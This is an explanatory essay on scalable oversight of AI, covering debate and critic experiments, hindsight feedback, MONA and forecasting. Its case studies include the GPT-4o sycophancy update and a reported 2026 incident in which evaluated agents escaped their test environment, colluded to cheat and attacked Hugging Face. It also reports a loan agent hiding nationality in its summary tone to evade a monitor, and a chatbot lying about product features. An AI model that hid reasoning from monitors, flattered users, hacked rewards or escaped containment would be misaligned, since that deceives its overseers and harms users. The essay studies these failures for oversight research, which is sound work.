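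Most AI judges did not improve. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, the only significant gain in that setting. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers told judges to start from a true or false general belief, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 7 and 10 points, but most others changed little. This matters because AI companies will want AI judges for the many cases people don't have time to read.

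Most of the larger AI judges already scored high before the debate, so a person who had asked one of them for the answer would probably have scored far above the human result of 57.6%, provided the model answered honestly. Debate is meant for situations where that honesty can't be assumed.

### When a critic helps an AI judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines why debate helps in some cases and not in others. In its debates, a strong AI model solves a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic says whether the solution is right, and a weaker model gives the verdict. The paper compares this with "open consultancy", in which the strong model argues alone for the solution it has chosen. This is a fairer comparison than making a consultant defend a wrong answer half the time, which would make almost any rival method look good.

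The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of strong and weak models and made no difference in the other two. The gains were 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. They came mainly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions, which is a more serious mistake than rejecting right ones if the verdicts are used for training.

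Critics helped only when they were better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked their claims. One judge that gained nothing from a critic had done its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts when working alone, but in only 16–31% when a critic was present. Human overseers show a similar complacency, checking less when something else seems to be doing the checking.

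Rebuttals after the first critique added nothing, so a single critique was as useful as a full debate and cheaper. But nobody had instructed these critics to mislead the judge, and a rebuttal might matter more against a critic that lies. Because they had only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues present the two conditions as a well-supported hypothesis, and leave open whether the method works on tasks without checkable answers.

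Developers also want to use debate in training, where a model has thousands of chances to find the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on maths problems, using the verdicts of a weaker Gemini model as the reward. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the solutions got worse, because the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic that was rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

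The critic had to be restricted too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but also prevented the critic from explaining difficult points. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training will probably produce models that exploit the judge.

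### Letting the AI systems settle their disagreement

Another approach is to have the AI systems try to work out who is right before the judge decides. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* on 620 cases in which two strong models gave different answers to an expert-level question and exactly one was right. The models looked for the source of their disagreement, and after each exchange either could keep its answer or adopt the other's. A much weaker model then gave the verdict. Its average accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 49.2% after a debate in which neither model could change its answer.

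One of the two answers was always right, so a judge picking at random would have scored 50%, and debate did no better than that. The judge did better, at 57.0%, when simply shown two independent arguments, with no exchange between the models.

It is less clear that the winning method helped anyone to judge. When the two models agreed, one of the weak judges accepted their conclusion in 605 of 607 cases, so it was passing on their answer. Always following the better model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than the whole procedure, but an overseer would have to know which model was better.

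Jiang and colleagues assume that both models reason honestly. That assumption may be reasonable for catching ordinary mistakes, but it removes much of the reason for having an overseer. If the two models agree on something false, by accident or otherwise, their judge will almost certainly approve it. Stronger judges did slightly better with debate, perhaps because they could follow the arguments and learn from the disagreement.

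### Judges who know that the AI is usually right

In many of these experiments, the judge has no reason to favour one side in advance. Real overseers, however, usually know what the AI system recommends and that it tends to be right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recreated this situation by telling people that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Its answers were right 75% of the time.

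In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions about law, medicine or the constructed language Lojban. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they questioned the model, still significantly below the model's own 75%. Half of them had first read arguments for both possible answers, much like a very short debate. The arguments made no significant difference overall, but the people who read them were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong. Overseers are meant to catch such errors, so this may be the study's most encouraging result, although the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

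The second study gave people much more time. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All of them saw the model's answer and reasoning, and half also received a list of points to check, written by the same model. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Ten other people who researched the questions without AI assistance also scored 73%, and two of them beat all 106 assisted participants.

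After doing their research, people became more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, so someone who checks five claims and confirms four may feel reassured even though the answer depends on the fifth. More time for checking would not necessarily help them and could make them worse at spotting the error.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with an AI assistant outperformed both the assistant and people working alone. On the factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to be right. The successful participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and copied the assistant on the rest. That strategy works less well as AI systems come to know everything their overseers know.

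In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern leading model. Carro and colleagues' study isn't such a test, because their consultant defended the false statement half the time.

### How far behind can the judge be?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled what happens to oversight as the AI system pulls ahead of its overseer. They treated oversight as a game and rated the players with Elo scores, the system that chess uses. If the overseer's rating in the game is *G* and the other system's is *H*, the overseer wins with probability

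1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. An overseer who is 400 points behind wins about 1 game in 11.

Engels and colleagues distinguished a model's rating in a particular game from its general ability, which they measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They assumed that a game rating stays flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off once the model plays as well as anyone can. As one would hope, more capable judges won more often in debates about factual questions, and more capable debaters were no better at misleading them.

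They then considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next once people trust it. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply: if two steps each succeed 80% of the time, both succeed 64% of the time. Adding steps makes the gap in ability at each step smaller but adds chances to fail. The best number of steps depends on how quickly the overseer and the model it oversees each get better at their roles as general ability increases.

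For a general gap of 400 points, the estimated chance of success with the best number of steps was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding hidden flaws in code and 9.4% for a simulated escape. The debate result is barely above the 50% that a judge would get by picking a side at random. It can't be compared directly with the other results, because a random player almost never wins those games.

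Recchia and colleagues also object that the questions stayed equally difficult while the judges became more capable, so the stronger judges may have known more of the answers already. If so, their success is weak evidence about how judges would perform when the questions are too hard for them and the debaters are more capable than they are.

### Every one of these questions had an answer

The judges and the help they received differed across these experiments, but the researchers always had an answer key before the judge decided.

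| Study | Questions | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Statements about ten technologies | Published sources |
| Elasky and colleagues | Programming problems and logic puzzles | Test cases and hidden solutions |
| Kenton and colleagues | Competition-style maths problems | Reference answers |
| Jiang and colleagues | Expert-level exam questions | Reference answers |
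| Recchia and colleagues | Law, medicine and Lojban | Answers verified by experts |
| Engels and colleagues (debate) | Facts, reading and logic | Answer keys of existing datasets |

The 2024 experiments by Khan's and Kenton's teams also used questions with known answers, since otherwise nobody could tell whether the judge was right. Carro and colleagues' answers are somewhat less reliable than the others, because the team wrote the statements itself and no subject expert checked them.

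Two of Carro and colleagues' statements mention the future. One is that the consultancy firm McKinsey estimates there will be between 2,000 and 5,000 working quantum computers by 2030. This is true because McKinsey published that estimate, whether or not the computers are ever built. The other is that scientists have expressed serious concerns about "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. The judge only has to decide whether scientists have expressed these concerns, not whether such organisms would cause a disaster. A debate about a company's safety report could likewise establish only what the report predicts, and the overseer could mistake this for evidence of what will happen.

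Success on questions with known answers is still useful, because much of what an overseer approves depends on present facts, such as whether a program contains a hidden flaw or an agent misread a payslip. If judges could not recognise the truth even when the evidence settles a question, there would be little reason to trust them to judge forecasts.

The reverse doesn't follow. The honest side in a debate about a maths problem can point to the faulty step, but when the debate is about how wrongly refused claimants will cope next year, both sides may be honest, well informed and wrong. The judge also needs to estimate a probability. Someone who always picks the more likely outcome can score well in a two-way test and still be unable to tell a 2% risk of disaster from a 20% risk, because "it won't happen" is the better bet in both cases.

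In a known-answer debate, the experimenter also chooses the question and writes down the two possible answers in advance. The judge therefore never has to think of possible effects, such as people giving up on a confusing application form. A real overseer has to think of them, and may approve a harmful system after several excellent debates about the wrong effects.

Finally, these tests don't measure how well a judge weighs one thing against another. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) suggests that researchers could give each possible answer a value, such as a quality rating, instead of marking it right or wrong. That would allow a wider range of questions, but somebody would have to supply the values, and that person may be as insensitive to scope as the judge.

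### Forecasts without a judge

A few researchers have tested whether discussion between AI models improves forecasts of real events. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, used 202 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting tournament, all published after the models' training data ended. Three models made separate forecasts, read one another's reasons and then revised their forecasts.

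When the three models came from different companies and had the same information, their average error on a logarithmic scale fell from 0.501 to 0.481, which means the typical probability they gave to the actual outcome rose from about 61% to 62%. Groups of three identical models did not improve. The gain was statistically significant in only one of four set-ups, and Schneider and Schramm did not adjust for having tested all four.

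Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, had more success by giving each model some documents that the others had not seen. On 250 questions from a prediction market, the forecasting error was 13% lower than with the best rival method. Most of the benefit disappeared when all the models read the same documents. Debaters who help with forecasts should therefore probably each do their own research, instead of arguing over the same documents.

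In both studies the models cooperated, and no weaker judge had to decide whom to believe. The studies show that exchanging reasons can improve a forecast a little, but not that it can help an overseer who couldn't have made the forecast.

### An experiment that would test this directly

A direct test would ask judges to predict the effects of real approvals. Suppose a government plans to introduce AI claims agents in 300 local offices and draws lots to decide which 150 go first. No office can both adopt the agent and do without it, but because the order is random, the offices that wait show what would have happened in the others without the agent.

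The judges would be officials who approve such systems. For each office, they would estimate the probability of specific effects with and without the agent, for example that more than 5% of refused claimants will be behind on their rent six months later. The researchers would then assign each judge at random to one of four kinds of help:

- no assistance;
- one AI model's own forecast, with its reasons;
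- the same forecast with a critique from another model;
- a debate between two models that have done separate research.

In some sessions, the researchers would instruct a model to defend a deliberately misleading forecast, without telling the judge. After six months, they would compare every estimate with the results. Judges who see a debate should do at least as well as someone who copies the model's forecast when the model is honest, and much better when it is misleading. A method that passed only the first test would improve forecasts without providing any oversight.

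The judges would also list the effects they expected before getting any help. The researchers could later check whether any judge had listed the serious harms, and whether the debaters had raised any that the judges had missed. To test how the judges weigh harms against benefits, the researchers could vary the number of people affected and ask how much harm each judge would accept for a given benefit, much as Toma and Bell did with public programmes.

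Such an experiment would have to be large. If debate helped as much as discussion did in Schneider and Schramm's best case, and results varied as they did there, the researchers would need about 270 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. They would need about 900 if results varied as much as they did when each model had different information. Three hundred offices would all be running the same agent, so they would share any hidden flaw and would not supply 300 independent answers. The researchers would need many different systems and several years.

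They could save time by using past approvals whose results the judges don't know and which are missing from the models' training data. Obscure cases would work best, but the approvals that did the most harm tend to be famous.

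## Can the effects of a system be foreseen before it is approved?

A harm that a system's overseers didn't expect has three possible explanations. It may have been unknowable, because no evidence that anyone could reasonably have gathered pointed to it. The overseers may have overlooked it, because nobody drew the right conclusion from the available evidence. Or somebody may have foreseen it, but the overseers gave it too little weight in their decision.

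Suppose the benefits agent starts wrongly refusing farm workers in its second year. If a new law has changed how farms pay their workers, the effect was probably unknowable when the office approved the agent. If 40 local offices each corrected one such refusal during the trial and nobody compared the cases, the office overlooked the effect. If the director read a forecast of 2,000 wrong refusals and signed anyway, the director may have given it too little weight.

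Anders' account clearly fits only effects that people foresaw but gave too little weight, since he was mainly writing about people who already knew what the bomb would do. Even in that case, the director may have imagined the 2,000 people quite well and cared more about pleasing the minister.

Whether an effect was unknowable or overlooked depends on how much work it is fair to expect, since a larger test would reveal many errors that a small one misses. It is easy to judge this unfairly after something has gone wrong, because the one warning that was right stands out and people forget the dozens of similar warnings that came to nothing.

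### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He mentioned a British royal commission from the early days of the motor car, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

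Wiener also worried that understanding would come too late, but his reason was that machines are fast. Collingridge's dilemma also applies to slow technologies, because people adapt to them. After two years with the agent, the benefits office may have let most of its caseworkers go. It could still switch the agent off, but too few people would be left to decide the claims.

Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this. He recommended choosing technologies that are easy to correct and actively looking for signs that a decision was wrong. Suppose, for example, that one system has a 10% chance of a hidden fault, but its owner would notice the fault and withdraw the system within 4 days. Another has only a 2% chance of a similar fault, but withdrawing it would take a year. The expected exposure to the fault is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 days for the first system and 0.02 × 365 = 7.3 days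 for the second. By this measure, the first system is about 18 times safer, even though people understand it less well. This comparison does not hold if a single day of the fault would be catastrophic, or if nobody would notice the harm within 4 days.

### Rating advice after seeing where it led

In RLHF, people rate an answer as soon as they have read it. But the value of advice depends on what happens when someone follows it, so a rating of advice is partly a forecast. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call this foresight feedback and point out that the AI system can influence the forecast. The system can get a higher rating by giving better advice or by making the person more optimistic about bad advice.

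With hindsight feedback, an evaluator rates advice after seeing its results. Real results can take a long time to arrive, and it would often be unethical to let people suffer them, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. A user gets advice and makes a decision, an AI model simulates what follows, and the evaluator then gives a rating. In their theory, a foresight rating is the average value of the outcomes the user expects after reading the advice, and a hindsight rating is the average value of the outcomes the simulating model predicts. If developers keep the conversation out of that model's instructions, a misleading answer cannot improve the simulated outcome.

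The main test used a shopping chatbot. The chatbot could see the prices and features of three products, while customers could only ask about them. Customers scored 0 if they bought nothing and −1 if they bought something that lacked the feature they needed. If they bought something suitable, their score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price they paid. During training, another AI model played the customers.

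Under ordinary RLHF, the customers' ratings rose steadily while their actual scores fell below zero. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three available had it. The chatbot trained with ordinary RLHF claimed that two did, while the one trained with hindsight told the customer that none did.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people, half of whom used each chatbot.

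| | Trained with immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning whether the product was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

On average, people who used the first chatbot would have been better off buying nothing. Their immediate ratings did not reflect this and had no detectable relation to how well they had done. A company that compared the two chatbots by customer satisfaction would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one.

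This is good evidence that immediate ratings can be useless, but weaker evidence about foresight. The "outcome" in the human study was whether the television had the right feature, a fact that was already in the chatbot's table and that the chatbot had hidden from customers. To do the same for the benefits agent, a simulation would have to predict who appeals after a refusal, who borrows money and who loses their flat. Evaluators would see only the effects that the simulating model predicted. The main claim in *RLHS* is that the chatbot has no incentive to exploit the simulator's mistakes, but a mistake would still mislead the evaluator even if the chatbot did not exploit it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

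### Approving steps without waiting for results

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) recommend almost the opposite. They worry that agents that learn from results over many steps may discover plans that no overseer understands. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. The score in Go is never wrong, but when a reward only roughly matches what people want, a baffling plan may be brilliant or may exploit the mismatch, and overseers often can't tell which.

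In ordinary reinforcement learning, training adjusts each action to maximise the sum of rewards from then on, *r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ and so on. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", maximises only *r*₁ + *a*₁, where *a*₁ is the overseer's estimate of how useful that step will be later. Only the overseer looks ahead, and the agent gains nothing from preparing a trick that would increase its reward three steps later, because later rewards don't count towards the earlier step.

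In one experiment, an AI model rewrote invented loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided each one from the rewritten version. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. In these applications, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time, so the first model had a strong incentive to use nationality despite the penalty.

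With ordinary training, the agent learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh teacher with $61,468 of income and $61,113 of expenses as having a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that the same figures left very little disposable income. The monitor almost never flagged the summaries. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decisions, and the agent scored about as well as it could without cheating.

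The monitor may not have caused the agent to hide the information. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still encoded nationality in the tone. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning it.

Next they judged the first step by its results. They had a fixed copy of the model finish each application and used the quality of its decision as the approval for the summary. The cheating returned, because a slanted summary led that copy to better decisions. Approval therefore has to depend on whether a step *seems* good to the overseer, not on what it leads to. The overseer can still put a lot of work into that judgment, and Farquhar and colleagues mention prediction markets and whole research projects as possible sources for it.

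The MONA paper discusses Liang and colleagues' proposal to use hindsight feedback. Flattering or misleading a customer takes only one step, so MONA does not prevent it and other methods would be needed. Hindsight feedback addresses this problem, but it gives an agent that acts over many steps a reason to manipulate the results.

Both arguments seem right for the cases they cover, but they differ on which of the overseer's weaknesses is more dangerous. Hindsight feedback is useful when people forecast badly and results are easy to see and hard to fake, as with a television. MONA is safer when an agent could tamper with the results, but it relies completely on the overseer's forecast. If the overseer of the benefits agent doesn't know that strict deadlines make claimants give up, MONA will train the agent to set strict deadlines whenever they look efficient.

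MONA also has a drawback, because an agent that learns only what overseers approve of in advance will rarely find anything like AlphaGo's surprising move. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of that time, because those systems still posed limited risks.

### Working out what the evaluator believed

A developer could also let the evaluator make a mistaken forecast and correct for it afterwards. In an early experiment at OpenAI, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People rated videos of the hand and sometimes approved when it was only in front of the ball, so training rewarded the wrong behaviour. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating each rating as a judgement of what the person believed had happened. If someone approves of a video because they think the hand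 has grasped the ball, the developer learns that this person values grasping.

One approach is to assume that a person judges behaviour by its features. Their rating is the sum, over all features, of how strongly they believe the feature is present times how much they value it. The behaviour's true value is the same sum, but with how strongly each feature is actually present. If the developer knows the ratings and the beliefs, the only unknown is how much the person values each feature, and sometimes there is enough information to solve for this.

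Suppose an evaluator scores two videos by whether a hand grasped a ball and whether it scratched a table. They give the first video 10 points because they believe the hand grasped the ball without scratching the table. They give the second 4 points because they believe the hand grasped the ball and scratched the table. A grasp is therefore worth 10 points to them and a scratch −6. If the hand in the first video actually missed the ball and scratched the table out of the camera's view, the behaviour was worth −6, and training should discourage it despite the evaluator's score of 10.

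This fails if the evaluator never believes anything is scratched, because then the ratings contain no information about how much they mind scratches. More generally, the evaluator's beliefs have to vary enough to cover the combinations of features that can occur. The developer also has to know what the evaluator believed. Lang and Forré suggest that large AI models could approximate those beliefs well enough, but their work is theoretical and they haven't tested this.

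The proposal corrects mistaken beliefs only about effects the evaluator already has some opinion on. If nobody in the benefits office has ever thought about people who abandon a confusing form, there is no belief to correct. The theory also assumes that value is proportional to how strongly a feature is present, but people don't judge harm in proportion to the number of people harmed.

### Learning from events that have already happened

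The most direct way to improve at foresight is to make forecasts and see what happens. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model this way. They collected news articles up to a certain date and paired them with a yes-or-no question about something that would be settled later. Using only those articles, the model gave a probability. Another model, with access to later news, determined what had happened.

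The reward was log(*p*) if the event happened and log(1 − *p*) if it didn't, where *p* was the probability the model gave. A model that gives a probability of 90% loses about 0.1 points if the event happens and 2.3 if it doesn't. The average reward is highest when the stated probability matches the model's actual estimate, which makes this reward suitable for training calibrated forecasts.

After training the model on 5,120 questions, Turtel and colleagues tested it on 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting website Metaculus, all about later events. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, fell from 0.247 to 0.179. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the model had almost no useful skill before training. Afterward, it beat a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters, which scored 0.211.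 The average gap between its stated probabilities and how often events happened fell from about 22 percentage points to 10.

Turtel and colleagues didn't compare their model with human forecasters, but the Forecasting Research Institute regularly compares AI models with people on ForecastBench. In October 2025, it reported that superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, were still ahead, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best AI model. These scores can't be compared with those from Turtel and colleagues' test, which used different questions. From the trend, the institute projected that AI would catch up in about November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. AI models have improved a great deal since that report, so the best may well have caught up by now.

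Even a forecaster better than any person would solve only part of an overseer's problem. These questions are mostly about events that people knew to ask about and that news reports would settle within days or weeks. Turtel and colleagues discarded any question that their second model couldn't settle with high confidence. That is sensible for training, but it would also exclude many questions about an AI system's effects. For example, news reports won't settle whether a chatbot has made its users more dependent on praise, and researchers could argue about it for years.

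Someone also has to think of an effect before asking for a forecast of it. An AI model could help people find effects they had overlooked by suggesting hundreds of possibilities, but someone would then have to decide which ones deserve a closer look.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI has published two accounts of the decision, which give an unusually clear picture of what the people who approved the update knew. Outsiders can't check most of the details, but OpenAI calls the approval "the wrong call" in the second account, so that account is not simply a defence.

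The update made the model sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, especially through flattery and agreement. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of memory, newer data and user feedback. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

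Before the release, OpenAI had four kinds of evidence:

- Tests on fixed sets of questions, including tests of the model's behaviour, generally looked good.
- Safety tests checked mostly for harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Experienced staff talked to the model at length, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that it "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about changes in its tone and style.

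People at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company was researching related topics such as emotional reliance. But that research wasn't yet part of the approval process. None of the tests that could decide a launch measured sycophancy, and nobody had asked the testers to look for it.

The company then had to choose between the good numbers and the testers' unease, and it released the update because the users in the trial had responded well. The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week and that the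 company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Almost all of this seems to have been knowable in advance. OpenAI could not have predicted in detail how millions of people would respond, but it didn't need to. In January 2025, three months before the update, Farquhar and colleagues used sycophancy as a standard example of what RLHF can cause. Testing the finished update for sycophancy would probably have found the problem.

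The failure was therefore mostly an overlooked effect. OpenAI knew that thumbs-up ratings can reward agreement, that it had just given those ratings more influence, and that experienced testers disliked the new tone, but apparently nobody connected these facts. OpenAI also says it hadn't fully recognised how many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, though it presumably had better information about this than anyone else. Such use had been less common a year earlier.

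OpenAI gave the testers too little weight, but that is a mistake about evidence, and Anders was concerned with the weight people give to harm. OpenAI doesn't say that anyone predicted the update would encourage people in a crisis and ignored it. If the testers thought only that the tone was unpleasant, a failure to feel for the users can't explain the decision. One sign that OpenAI may also have underweighted harm is that it already treated risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons as reasons to stop a launch, while problems with a model's personality could not formally stop one. That may be because a slightly worse conversation is easy to dismiss, even when it happens to millions of people.

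The good result of the user trial should have counted for very little, because people tend to like a flattering model. The trial would probably have looked good whether or not the update was sycophantic. Similarly, immediate ratings in the shopping experiment could not be used to distinguish the honest chatbot from the dishonest one.

The testers' unease was also weak evidence, but more useful. Suppose 1 update in 20 has a serious problem, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad updates and 30% of the good ones. If they report unease, the chance that the update is bad is 0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.3), or about 12%. The update is still probably fine. But if a bad update would seriously harm 1 in 10,000 of 500 million users, or 50,000 people, a 12% chance of that means an expected harm to about 6,000 people. A week of further tests on a change of personality seems a small burden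 in comparison. These rates are invented, but OpenAI could work out the real ones if it recorded what testers say before each launch.

Anders might have been pleased that the testers' feelings were a better guide than the measurements. But the testers were reacting to the model in front of them and didn't have to imagine any of the 500 million users. What they did is closer to his advice to examine what a device is built to do than to his exercises in picturing its victims.

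Afterwards, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to treat behavioural problems as possible reasons to stop a launch, and to let testers' judgments block one even when the metrics are good. It also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help users who later regret following bad advice, but it would help less when the model has encouraged someone's false beliefs, because that person may be just as satisfied a month later.

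The release did meet Collingridge's main requirement, because OpenAI noticed the problem within three days and still had the old version. Restoring it did not help people who had already acted on the model's advice, but it reversed a bad decision quickly.

### Warnings before the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating left a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), around 1,200 agents in separate environments had worked together on a message board to cheat on their task, and about 700 took part in the attack.

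OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the intrusion mainly to an internal research model that nobody had approved for release. The relevant approval was the decision to run the evaluation, so a staged release that begins with careful internal testing would have started with the step that caused the harm.

OpenAI could have foreseen the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models reach the open internet from their test environment in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warnings.

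"Missed" and "failed to act on" describe different problems. If the people responsible for the evaluation never heard about the observations in May, they missed the danger, and a central register of incidents might have prevented the attack. If they heard but thought the observations hardly mattered, they failed to act on them, and a register wouldn't have helped much. To blame a lack of imagination, one would also need to know whether anyone had considered that the agents might attack another company, because a person can know that an agent has reached the internet and still think of it as an untidy test.

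### An outside review of Anthropic's risk report

By contrast, METR had to judge a risk in its reviews of Anthropic before any such disaster had happened. METR evaluates AI systems and the dangers they might pose. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considered, among other things, whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that people didn't intend. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", and had discovered a gap in one of its safety classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

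Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They based this relatively brief review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing and METR says its conclusions didn't change.

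So the reviewers accepted the conclusion without accepting most of the argument for it. This can be reasonable, because showing that a system lacks the ability to do something terrible is often easier than predicting how it would use that ability. An overseer who is sure the system lacks the ability doesn't need to foresee much else, and a safety case can rest on that inability.

But the reason stops applying as models improve. Anthropic itself says that capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and that models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes. Even current abilities can be hard to establish. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra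 writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for a period of months.

An overseer who approves a model because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm could write down which abilities they assume it lacks and how they would find out if it gained them. Then somebody could notice when the approval is no longer justified.

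## What happened with nuclear weapons

Anders built his argument around nuclear weapons, so their history should fit it better than any other. The people responsible for these weapons badly misjudged their effects at least three times. A test in 1954 was far more powerful than its designers had predicted, war planners left fire out of their damage estimates for decades, and scientists noticed the danger to the world's climate only 37 years after Hiroshima. Each failure could have come from a lack of imagination, incomplete knowledge of physics, or the routines of the organisations involved.

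### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), the test's planners expected an explosion of 6 megatons (equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT) and got 15, about 1,000 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout reached inhabited atolls, and two days passed before the authorities evacuated 236 islanders. An article posted by the National Security Archive cites a later estimate that fallout may account for 55% of cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae.

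Fallout also contaminated the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. Later research put their exposure at 290 roentgens, about 74 times what the US Atomic Energy Commission allowed for its own staff. One crew member, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September of a liver illness that the radiation may have made worse. *Appetite for destruction* (van Munster and Sylvest, 2019) mentions that Anders gave a speech at a 1958 peace procession in Yaizu, the port the boat had returned to. He thought "experiment" was the wrong word for nuclear tests because they had real effects on people and the planet. The same could be said of the evaluation in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

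The mistake about the bomb's power was mainly an error in physics, which more sympathy for the islanders would not have corrected. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* explains that the designers underestimated how much the new lithium fuel would contribute to the explosion, although the exact reason for the miscalculation was still classified in 2014.

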